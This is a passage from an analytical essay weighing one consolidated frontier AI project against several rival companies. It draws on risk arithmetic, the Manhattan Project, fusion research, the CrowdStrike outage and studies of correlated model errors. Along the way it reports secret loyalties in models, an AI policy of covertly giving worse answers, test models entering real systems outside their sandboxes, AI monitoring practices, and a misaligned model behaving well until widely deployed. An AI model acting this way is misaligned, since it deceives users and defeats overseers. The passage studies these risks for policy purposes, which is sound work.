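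This would limit the project's commercial power much more than its technical power. The commenter would let the project build AI agents that do AI research. Davidson and colleagues consider such agents especially dangerous because a leader could use them to create secret loyalties. A loyalty hidden in the base model might also survive the companies' later training and end up in all their products.

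The companies would be the best outside inspectors in this arrangement. With the weights, and not just access over the internet, they could study the model's inner workings. But they might also need to see the project's training data and code to find a well-hidden loyalty in the model. If the project refused, the companies could complain, but they could not legally train a replacement. The commenter acknowledged that more work was needed on whether anyone could reliably limit the project's power.

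### Power is already concentrated in private companies

Even if the companies stayed separate, power would not be widely spread. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, argues that a handful of private companies already decide who can work at the frontier. He cites an Anthropic policy under which its AI could secretly give worse answers when users seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski argues that good intentions are not a governance system and objects that the company thought the decision was its to make.

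He wants a publicly supported research commons where scientists could work on frontier AI without joining those companies. That would create a centre of expertise outside the companies, but scientists there might also make critical attempts.

Five separate companies also have five chief executives, any of whom might try to seize power. If each had an independent 2% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 9.6%. A single project with a 5% risk would then be safer. Davidson and colleagues think the danger is significantly higher with a single project, though still serious with several, because a single project would have no comparable rivals to expose or resist a plot. They also expected the number of frontier projects to fall, which would make the comparison less favourable to separate companies. However, the number has risen since 2023, by the earlier count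 based on Epoch's scores.

### Should more people hold a dangerous weapon?

Another commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's post said they would not want other weapons of mass destruction to be "pluralized" and did not see why more organisations should control powerful AI. One author agreed that some technologies should not be widely shared, but asked whether regulation and strong security could restrict them without reducing the number of projects.

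In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson and colleagues propose different access rules for different AI abilities. They would share strategic ability widely, because it would mostly be useful and is dangerous mainly when one person has it alone. They would give hacking abilities first to the people who protect critical systems. They would keep military abilities from the public but have several government bodies oversee them. A single project could follow the same rules, but enforcing them would still be a problem.

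### When no human ends up with the power

A third commenter made the more basic objection that concentrated power is a danger of this kind only if people keep control of the AI. If a misaligned AI takes over, it makes little difference which company or government built it. The commenter would prefer rule by almost any human group to permanent loss of human control. A co-author replied that it "isn't obvious" whether a human dictatorship is better or worse than an AI one, and that some dictatorships could be worse than extinction.

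A coup could also lead to an AI takeover. A would-be dictator who replaced soldiers and officials with misaligned AI might win power for a while and then lose it to the AI. Preventing coups would therefore prevent some AI takeovers.

### Comparing takeover with dictatorship

In a simple comparison with made-up numbers, a merger cuts the chance of AI takeover by two-fifths. If no takeover happens, the chance of a human dictatorship is 5% with several projects and 15% with one. The table shows how the result depends on the initial takeover risk.

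| Takeover risk, several projects | Takeover risk, one project | Dictatorship risk, several projects | Dictatorship risk, one project | One project is better if takeover is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 4.8% | 14.6% | 4.9 times as bad as dictatorship |
| 20% | 12% | 4.0% | 13.2% | 1.15 times as bad |
| 50% | 30% | 2.5% | 10.5% | 0.4 times as bad |

In the first row, a merger prevents two percentage points of takeover risk and adds almost ten of dictatorship risk, so it makes sense only for someone who considers a takeover much worse than a dictatorship. In the last row, it prevents 20 points and adds eight, so it would be worthwhile even if a dictatorship were twice as bad as a takeover. This explains part of the disagreement between MIRI and Forethought, because Forethought's researchers think a takeover is much less likely than MIRI's do.

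But people who agree on the initial takeover risk can still disagree about how much a merger would reduce it. Forethought doubts that the reduction would be large. If takeover risk stayed at 20%, the merger would only make a dictatorship more likely, however bad a takeover would be.

Better checks would also change the result. If they lowered the single project's risk of dictatorship, given no takeover, from 15% to 10%, the middle row would favour a merger even for someone who thought a takeover was only 0.6 times as bad as a dictatorship. Forethought's researchers likewise think the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement probably matters more than the choice between them. But a good version of either depends heavily on the US government, which would have to run the single project or regulate several companies well.

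## What is lost when fewer approaches are tried?

A well-supervised single project could still choose the wrong safety method. If the law stopped everyone else from trying a different one, perhaps nobody would find the right one in time. Since the 1950s, economists have studied the similar problem of how many designs a government should pay for when it can't tell which will work.

### Why parallel research pays

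Suppose three independent methods each have a 30% chance of working. The chance that all three fail is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%, so there is a 66% chance that at least one works. This is the same formula that gave the risk from repeated critical attempts, but here it gives the chance of a success. Each extra method adds less than the one before, with the chance rising from 30% with one method to 51% with two, 66% with three and 76% with four.

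Richard Nelson worked on the problem at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. In a 1961 paper he used the example of a new fighter plane. The Air Force can build one or more prototypes, each costing $10 million and taking 20 months. A prototype has a 40% chance of being good, in which case finishing the plane takes another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise finishing it takes another $100 million and 50 months. If several prototypes are good, the Air Force picks one and drops the rest.

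In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011), the economist F. M. Scherer pointed out that Nelson had left out an option. The Air Force could build one prototype and start another only if the first turned out badly. The last column of the table counts each month of delay as costing $1 million, as Nelson did.

| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months | $148 million |
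| Two at once | $88 million | 51 months | $139 million |
| Three at once | $91 million | 46 months | $137 million |
| Up to three, one after another | $80 million | 66 months | $146 million |

Trying designs one at a time is cheapest if there is no hurry, but trying three at once is best if delay is expensive. A project that could safely wait for decades would therefore lose less by testing one safety method at a time than a project racing China would.

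Scherer also found that funding more approaches is worthwhile when success is very valuable and each approach is unlikely to work. Both conditions seem true of AI safety. Trying approaches one at a time makes more sense if each finished project teaches researchers how to do the next one better, and less sense if teams working side by side can learn from each other.

### When this works for AI safety

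Extra teams raise the chance of a success only if their approaches differ. If two of the three teams use the same method, the chance falls from 66% to 51%, and if all three do, it falls to 30%. Competition doesn't guarantee variety. In a simple model by the economist Pankaj Tandon, competing companies duplicate each other's research more than is good for society.

Having several companies try different approaches makes each company's system safer only if they share what they find. If three companies each have an independent 30% chance of finding a method that works, there is a 66% chance that at least one of them will. But if they keep their methods secret, each company's own system still has only a 30% chance of being safe.

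Finally, trying more approaches helps only if a failed trial is survivable. If Nelson's Air Force builds a bad prototype, it loses $10 million and 20 months. If three developers each use a different method on a system that could cause an irreversible catastrophe, all three systems are safe only 2.7% of the time. In Davidson's example, two of five projects solve alignment, which is a good result if the other three failures are survivable and a terrible one if they aren't. Trying many methods on weak models is safety research, but each trial on a dangerous model adds a critical attempt.

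Researchers therefore have to pick the right method using survivable tests, which may be misleading. Suppose every method that works passes the test, but the test catches only half of the methods that would fail on a more capable system. The developer makes one critical attempt with a method that passed, or none if no method passed.

| Methods tested | No attempt | Safe attempt | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
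| One | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| Three | 4% | 44% | 52% |

Testing more methods makes a safe attempt more likely, but it also makes a catastrophe more likely, because there are more chances for a bad method to pass the test. If the developer would have gone ahead regardless of the test result, testing more methods reduces the risk of catastrophe from 70% to 56%. With a perfect test, there would be no catastrophes, and trying three methods would more than double the chance of a safe attempt.

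*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research, 2026) reports that standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from deliberately misaligned ones, such as "Hacker-Opus". Better tests may therefore be worth more than a fourth or fifth alignment method.

### Several methods under one authority

Developers can merge without settling on one method. In early 1942, the American atomic bomb programme had three possible ways to enrich uranium (gaseous diffusion, centrifuges and electromagnets) and could also make plutonium in a reactor. According to the Department of Energy's *Difficult Choices*, a review that May found no front runner and recommended pushing all four methods towards full production.

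The laboratories competed even though they had the same funder. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, scientists at each institution knew that meetings in November 1942 would decide which methods survived. Berkeley's electromagnetic method had taken the lead, and one committee considered pursuing it alone. Instead, Atomic Archive recounts, officials cancelled the centrifuge and took the other three methods to full scale without building pilot plants.

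The Manhattan Project was right to pursue several methods at once. The uranium in the Hiroshima bomb came from gaseous diffusion combined with electromagnetic separation, and the Nagasaki bomb used plutonium. The programme also had the money to hedge. According to the Department of Energy, President Roosevelt approved what became an investment of more than $2 billion. An AI project might find hedging harder, because chips used for a third safety method would not be available for a larger model.

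The centrifuge, a method of enriching uranium, shows the drawback of having one authority decide. Engineers couldn't make it work in 1942, and once American officials dropped it, no rival American programme existed to continue the work. Scherer notes that it later became the method poorer countries preferred; Iran's programme uses it.

After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, sooner than Western experts expected, Ernest Lawrence and Edward Teller argued for a second American weapons laboratory to speed up work on the hydrogen bomb. The United States opened it at Livermore, California, in September 1952. According to the laboratory's own history, its young scientists set out to make it a "new ideas" laboratory (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2022)).

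Livermore's first nuclear test, in March 1953, was a fizzle. The laboratory survived, and in 1957 it won the job of designing the warhead for the Navy's Polaris missile, which one of its managers later called a turning point in weapon design (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2002)). Livermore has an obvious interest in telling the story this way. But early failure followed by success is a pattern Nelson's argument would lead us to expect from a newcomer, provided that the first failure does no lasting harm.

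The two laboratories also had a reason to try different approaches. *Warhead politics*, a thesis on their history, describes an informal rule against duplicating each other's work and support in Congress for competition between them. A government that owned several AI laboratories could impose a similar rule, but separate companies have no reason to follow one.

The United States no longer carries out nuclear test explosions, and Los Alamos National Laboratory says this makes it more important for Los Alamos and Livermore to review each other's work. An AI project preparing a critical attempt similarly couldn't safely test whether its design was dangerous. A second team with its own methods could look for mistakes without building another system. However, the government founded Livermore to get a more powerful weapon sooner, and a second AI laboratory with that purpose would probably make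 critical attempts happen sooner.

### Did fusion research narrow too early?

Fusion power is the usual example of a field that committed to one design too soon. Fusion reactors are meant to get energy by joining light atomic nuclei, which requires confining an extremely hot gas, called a plasma, with magnets or by other means. In the 1950s and 1960s researchers tried several kinds of magnetic container. Then Soviet scientists reported unusually good results from a doughnut-shaped one, the tokamak, and laboratories around the world dropped most of their other work to build tokamaks.

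By 1997 about 85% of the US fusion programme was tokamak research. *Fusion Research with a Future*, by Robert Hirsch and two co-authors in Issues in Science and Technology, complained that the goal of practical fusion power had become confused with that of getting power from tokamaks. It cited a comparison in which the core of ITER, a planned international tokamak, cost about 30 times as much as that of a fission reactor with similar heat output. It called for smaller machines that used fuels producing less radiation, and estimated that such fuels had received well under 1% of the money spent on the main approach.

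The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Fusion Energy Program* (1995), a report for the US Congress, found that the narrowing was mostly due to tight budgets and that many fusion researchers considered it premature. The best-known project cancelled was a machine at Livermore that used a rival design, the magnetic mirror. It cost $246 million, according to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs*. The government shut it down in February 1986, on the day of its dedication, and nobody ever turned it on (Beautiful Public Data's *The Mirror Fusion Test Facility*).

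One reader of Forethought's post on centralisation used fusion to argue that a single AI project would be slow. Another replied that the real limits were materials, electronics and manufacturing, so centralisation was probably a result of fusion's difficulty, not its cause. Good evidence supports this reply. *The SPARC Toroidal Field Model Coil Program* (2023) reports that the strongest new fusion magnets use a superconducting tape that only recently became available at sufficient quality and volume and at a low enough cost. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison are trying the magnetic mirror again with such magnets, and expect it to hold plasma far better than earlier versions. If they are right, more money for mirrors in 1986 might not have helped much.

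Concentrating on tokamaks also produced results. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that fusion power in experiments had risen about 100-million-fold in 20 years, though the best American machine produced only about a quarter of the energy used to heat its plasma.

The first reader answered that much better designs might exist that nobody found because tokamaks took the funding. This is possible but hard to test. Part of the problem with narrowing early is that researchers don't get the results that would show whether it was a mistake. I think the materials explanation is better supported. There is still a case for preserving alternatives, because somebody has to remember an old design to try it with new magnets.

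If a merger slowed the search for ways to build AGI, people who want fewer critical attempts would see that as a benefit. They would lose something only if safety research narrowed too.

### How different are the companies' safety methods?

The leading companies may already be using fewer approaches than their number suggests. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare seven techniques from four families:

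- **Learning from feedback.** Ratings from people, or from another AI that follows written rules, steer the model's training.
- **Scalable oversight.** People supervise AI that is better than they are at the task, for example by judging a debate between two AIs, breaking a hard task into easier ones, or relying on a strong model to generalise well from a weak supervisor.
- **Interpretability.** Researchers find the internal patterns that represent something like honesty and adjust them.
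- **Safety by design.** Researchers build a different kind of AI. The example is Scientist AI, which would explain the world and answer questions instead of pursuing goals.

Training on human ratings is a default step for many language models, and all the most capable general-purpose systems use the same basic deep learning approach. Scientist AI would differ because developers would train its main parts from scratch for a different purpose. Closing one of several companies that use the usual methods would reduce variety less than closing the only group working on an alternative.

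Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that many of the seven techniques fail in the same ways, though they also found notable differences. Their analysis is theoretical and doesn't record which companies use which techniques. It also leaves out monitoring and safety testing, which companies rely on too.

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest companies, appear to monitor their internal AI agents in similar ways. Pistillo and colleagues found that both leave most of the checking to other AI systems. OpenAI's figures imply that it escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of its agents' coding sessions for review. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. One company's monitors may still work better than the other's, but outsiders can't easily compare them because each company decides what to publish, when to publish it, and which measures to use.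 Pistillo and colleagues want a common minimum standard for disclosure. That would make it easier to tell how much variety a merger would eliminate, and would help companies learn from each other if they didn't merge.

A single project could use several methods on the same system. If the three methods in the first example were compatible, and one working method was enough to make a system safe, using all three would give a single attempt a 66% chance of being safe, even if nobody knew which one worked. OpenAI lists this strategy, called defence in depth, among its core safety principles. It depends on the methods failing independently. In Dung and Mai's example, ten protections that each fail 10% of the time would all fail once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they always failed together.

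However, some methods can't easily be combined. Human ratings, AI ratings, weak supervision and interpretability mostly work with each other and with current training. Debate and task decomposition assume that a model learns its abilities and its good behaviour in the same process, so developers can't just add them at the end of training. Nobody yet knows whether Scientist AI could be combined with the rest.

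### Many safety researchers, few large training runs

One compromise is to let many groups research safety but only a few train the largest models. This fits the advice in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) to run projects in parallel during the early, cheap stages of development. For AI, failures in those early stages would also have to be survivable.

The compromise would work best for methods that researchers can test on small models or add to an existing one. Outside groups could develop these without making critical attempts, and a single project could adopt whichever worked. But the groups would need fairly capable models to study. Amodei thinks the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them, and outsiders who could use only old models would have the same problem. Selling them the weights of recent models would solve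 it but could lead to outside attempts. Letting them work on the project's own computers would probably be safer, as long as the project didn't choose only friendly researchers.

Methods that change how a model learns from the start are harder to accommodate, because testing them properly may take a large training run. A strict ban on such runs would stop outsiders from testing whether Scientist AI works at scale. A regulator could allow runs below the danger point, but would have to judge where that point is for an unfamiliar design.

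Safety research can also make AI more capable. Training on human ratings, for example, made models better at following instructions, so they became more useful as well as safer. A large, open community of safety researchers might therefore publish results that help outsiders reach a dangerous level sooner. For a similar reason, Hausenloy and colleagues propose that their project vet research before sharing it, though secrecy would limit how much the groups could learn from each other.

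The compromise would also leave outside researchers with only one project that could adopt their methods. Dung and Mai use the term "safety tax" for what a developer gives up to make a system safe, usually some of its performance. A project with no rivals could accept a higher safety tax than a company that might lose its customers. But its leaders could still reject a promising method because it was slow, expensive or came from outside the project, and then nobody else could legally try it on the most capable models.

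Governments could reduce this danger by setting aside part of the project's computing power for methods chosen by an independent panel. If the project's computing power grew fourfold a year, giving up a tenth of it would set the project back by about four weeks. Some of that share could go to methods nobody needs yet. Dung and Mai suggest keeping some methods in reserve, such as designs for AI that doesn't resist being shut down, in case current training starts producing AI that resists.

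## Could one failure be repeated everywhere?

A single project could use several safety methods and still put the same mistake into every copy of its AI. This could lead to a correlated failure, in which many systems fail in the same way at once because they share a cause. Ordinary software can also fail this way.

CrowdStrike, an American company, makes software that protects other organisations' computers from hackers. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), it released a routine update for Windows computers at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024. The update contained a faulty file, which a bug in CrowdStrike's checking process let through. Computers that received it crashed and kept restarting. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* gives Microsoft's count of about 8.5 million affected devices, less than 1% of all Windows computers but enough to disrupt hospitals and airlines.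 In Britain, more than half of family doctors' practices lost their main IT system, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

Computers running Linux or macOS kept working because they don't use the faulty file, as CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* explains. An organisation with a mix of operating systems would therefore have had some computers still working.

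### Copies of one model

In a monoculture, where farmers plant only one variety of a crop, a disease that kills one plant can kill them all. Similarly, if one developer's model spread across an economy, a flaw in it would appear in every bank, hospital and ministry that used it. Many companies could adapt a single project's model and sell it under their own brands, but most versions would probably inherit the original's flaws.

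Suppose 1,000 companies use AI to approve payments, and each system has a 1% chance of a serious flaw this year. If the systems are unrelated, about ten companies will have one. If they are all copies of one model, there is a 99% chance that no company will and a 1% chance that all 1,000 will. The average number of failures is the same, but other companies can help ten victims much more easily than a thousand.

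Copies of a misaligned AI could act together, unlike the computers that crashed in the CrowdStrike outage. Because the copies would share the same goals, many might seek power at about the same time, even if nobody had designed them to cooperate.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured a milder effect by simulating job applications. Twenty employers each ranked the same applicants for the same job and interviewed their top quarter. If all 20 had used one model, they would have interviewed the same people, and 75% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each employer picked a language model at random from a varied set, about 20% got none. If the employers had judged applicants independently, only about 0.3% would have got none. Some of the 20% were presumably poor candidates whom any sensible employer would reject, but using different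 models still gave applicants much less of a second chance than independent judgements would have.

### Do rival companies' models make the same mistakes?

Kim and colleagues also compared how models answer multiple-choice questions. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two good models will often agree on right answers. Among 71 models that answered about 14,000 questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while picking wrong answers at random would give 33%. Among 349 models on a second set of about 12,000 questions, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random picks.

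Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models of similar size or with the same basic design. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If that continues, frontier models will be the most likely to fail in the same ways.

Models can share more mistakes than random guessing would predict because some wrong answers are tempting to everyone. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this. They gave 38 models ten sets of test questions, five times each, and compared all 703 pairs of models. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers were. They then scored the pair's shared mistakes on a scale where 0 means no more than chance and 1 means the most possible.

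Tieman and Markou separately estimated how differently the models worked by compressing their answers to 100 open-ended prompts with ordinary file-compression software. If two models' answers take up much less space compressed together than apart, the answers share patterns. The pairs with the most patterns in common scored 0.167 for shared mistakes, and the pairs with the fewest scored 0.086. So variety roughly halved the shared mistakes but did not eliminate them. Comparing the answers by meaning did not help, since the most and least similar pairs scored almost the same.

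Two other experiments show why asking several models may not help much:

- *Forecasting.* In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the answers to 568 questions. The correlations between their errors were 0.74 to 0.82, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical in pattern. Human forecasters typically manage 0.1 to 0.3, although that range comes from earlier research on other questions.
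- *Law.* In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, which was worse than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model knew the answer to 98.4% of them, but the others outvoted it.

These are mistakes in exams and forecasts, not failures of alignment. Two models could make the same mistake about a law and still have different goals. The experiments make it hard to assume that rival developers' attempts would be independent, but they can't show how correlated those attempts would be.

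The causes of these shared errors are only partly known. Developers train on much of the same public text, use similar methods for steering their models, and sometimes train on the outputs of other companies' models. Kim and colleagues could test the effect of company, design and size, but not of shared training data, because companies mostly keep their data private. They found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of the questions both got wrong, and they knew of no public explanation.

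### One contractor and four companies

Companies can also share suppliers. In 2026, models from four American companies entered outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were supposed to attack fictional companies on computers without internet access, but the computers were online. All four companies had used the same contractor, Irregular, an Israeli start-up with about 45 employees, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?* and later statements.

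| Company | Date of disclosure | Outside organisations entered | Who confirmed Irregular's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | 3 | Anthropic |
| OpenAI | 4 August | 1 | OpenAI |
| Meta | 5 August | 1 | Meta |
| Google | 18 September | 3 | Irregular |

The Anthropic row comes from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and the OpenAI row from a statement by OpenAI (2026). CTV News reported Meta's statement. Google referred only to its "training partner", but Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Irregular confirmed the cause was the same. Some organisations may be counted more than once, because models from several companies targeted the same real website, whose name happened to match that of a fictional target.

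Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that the incidents were largely one problem at one supplier, not four companies independently losing control. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces all the disclosures to a single test scenario. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account that its three incidents happened in three different scenarios. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist, told The Record that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". The companies' statements do establish that the incidents involved a shared contractor and the same basic error, unintended internet access.

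Other incidents that summer had different causes. OpenAI treats its agents' attack on Hugging Face as separate. Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access in its own tests. An OpenAI model went out of bounds in those tests, and so did Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In October, agents probed Epoch AI's website during a test that a different contractor, Trajectory Labs, was running, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*.

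The models also behaved differently once they had a chance to notice that their targets were real. One Anthropic model continued, another convinced itself that it was still in a simulation, and a third stopped, as did Google's. Anthropic warns that this was not a controlled comparison, but the results suggest that a shared cause can put every system in the same danger without making them all respond the same way.

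### Adding a common cause to the arithmetic

The formula for independent attempts gave five developers with a 5% risk each a total risk of 22.6%. A simple way to allow for correlation is to suppose that, with probability *c*, all the attempts share one fate, so that they all succeed or all fail. Otherwise they are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then

*c* × *p* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*)

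If *c* is 0.5, the total is half of 5% plus half of 22.6%, or 13.8%.

| *c* | Total risk, five developers | Reduction from having only one developer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.6% | 17.6 points |
| 0.25 | 18.2% | 13.2 points |
| 0.5 | 13.8% | 8.8 points |
| 0.75 | 9.4% | 4.4 points |
| 1 | 5% | None |

The gain from consolidation shrinks in proportion to *c*. The break-even point for a single project also falls, from 22.6% to 13.8% when *c* is 0.5. Nobody knows the right value of *c*, and the 60% agreement that Kim and colleagues found isn't an estimate of it.

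Correlation can also favour consolidation. One catastrophe is as final as five, so total risk is lower when failures tend to coincide. A single project that made five attempts would probably reuse its staff, data and methods, so its attempts might be more alike than those of five rivals. If each attempt carried a 5% risk, and *c* were 0.8 for the project and 0.5 for the rivals, the total risk would be 8.5% for the project and 13.8% for the rivals.

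### How often systems fail, and how many fail together

The last calculation assumes that a single failure is enough for catastrophe. If working systems can contain a failed one, the number that fail at the same time also matters. Five independent developers would all fail together about once in 3.2 million cases. With *c* at 0.5, they would do so 2.5% of the time. A lone developer with the same risk per attempt would fail 5% of the time, leaving no working frontier system.

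A single project careful enough to cut its own risk to 2% would still be safer than the five rivals, even if they always contained any failure that left at least one of them working. If the rivals contained only half of their separate failures, their risk would be about 8%, so a single project would be safer even at the original 5%.

Hadshar hopes that aligned rivals would contain a misaligned AI. For five developers to be as safe as one, those rivals would have to stop about four in five failures. That figure doesn't depend on *c*. When all the attempts succeed or fail together, five developers carry the same 5% risk as one, so the comparison depends only on the cases where they fail separately. A high *c* does mean that containment affects the total risk less, whether it works well or badly.

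Correlation also weakens inspection. In the earlier example, there was a 94% chance that at least one of four rivals searching a model for a secret loyalty would find it. If there is a 50% chance that all four share blind spots and so succeed or fail together, the figure drops to 72%. Kim and colleagues found a similar problem when one model graded others. The grader marked wrong answers as right when it would have made the same mistake, so it overrated weaker models, especially those from its own company.

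A single project could preserve some variety by keeping a second model, built with different data and methods, to check the first. But it would have to pay for that model without pressure from a competitor, and the same managers would choose both designs.

The contractor's error also shows how a rival can help with detection. Anthropic began searching its records because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack, which was a different failure. Within two days it found its own incidents, the earliest of which dated from April. The two victims it managed to reach had noticed nothing. Anthropic then told Irregular, which notified OpenAI two days later. A single project might have had no outside disclosure to prompt the search.

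### Is one flaw in one place easier to repair?

Supporters of consolidation can reply that a flaw in one place needs only one repair. According to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026), Irregular's chief executive said his company fixed the setup error the same day, and that one repair covered every customer. If four contractors had made the same mistake, someone would have had to find it four times. The four companies also took seven weeks to tell the public, though Irregular says it had told all of them by late July. A regulator overseeing one project could demand a single report.

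CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, but computers that had already crashed could not simply download the correction, and people had to fix many of them by hand. About 99% of the Windows machines were back online by 29 July, ten days after the crash, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024). A developer that runs its model on its own servers could replace a faulty model for every customer at once, as long as the model did not resist and customers could manage without it in the meantime.

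CrowdStrike's remedy was to send future updates to a small group of computers first and watch for problems before sending them to the rest. A single AI project could do the same with each new model, and without rivals it could wait longer between stages. This would catch faults that show up early, like the one that crashed Windows. It would be less reliable against a misaligned model that recognised the trial and behaved well until its developer had installed it everywhere.
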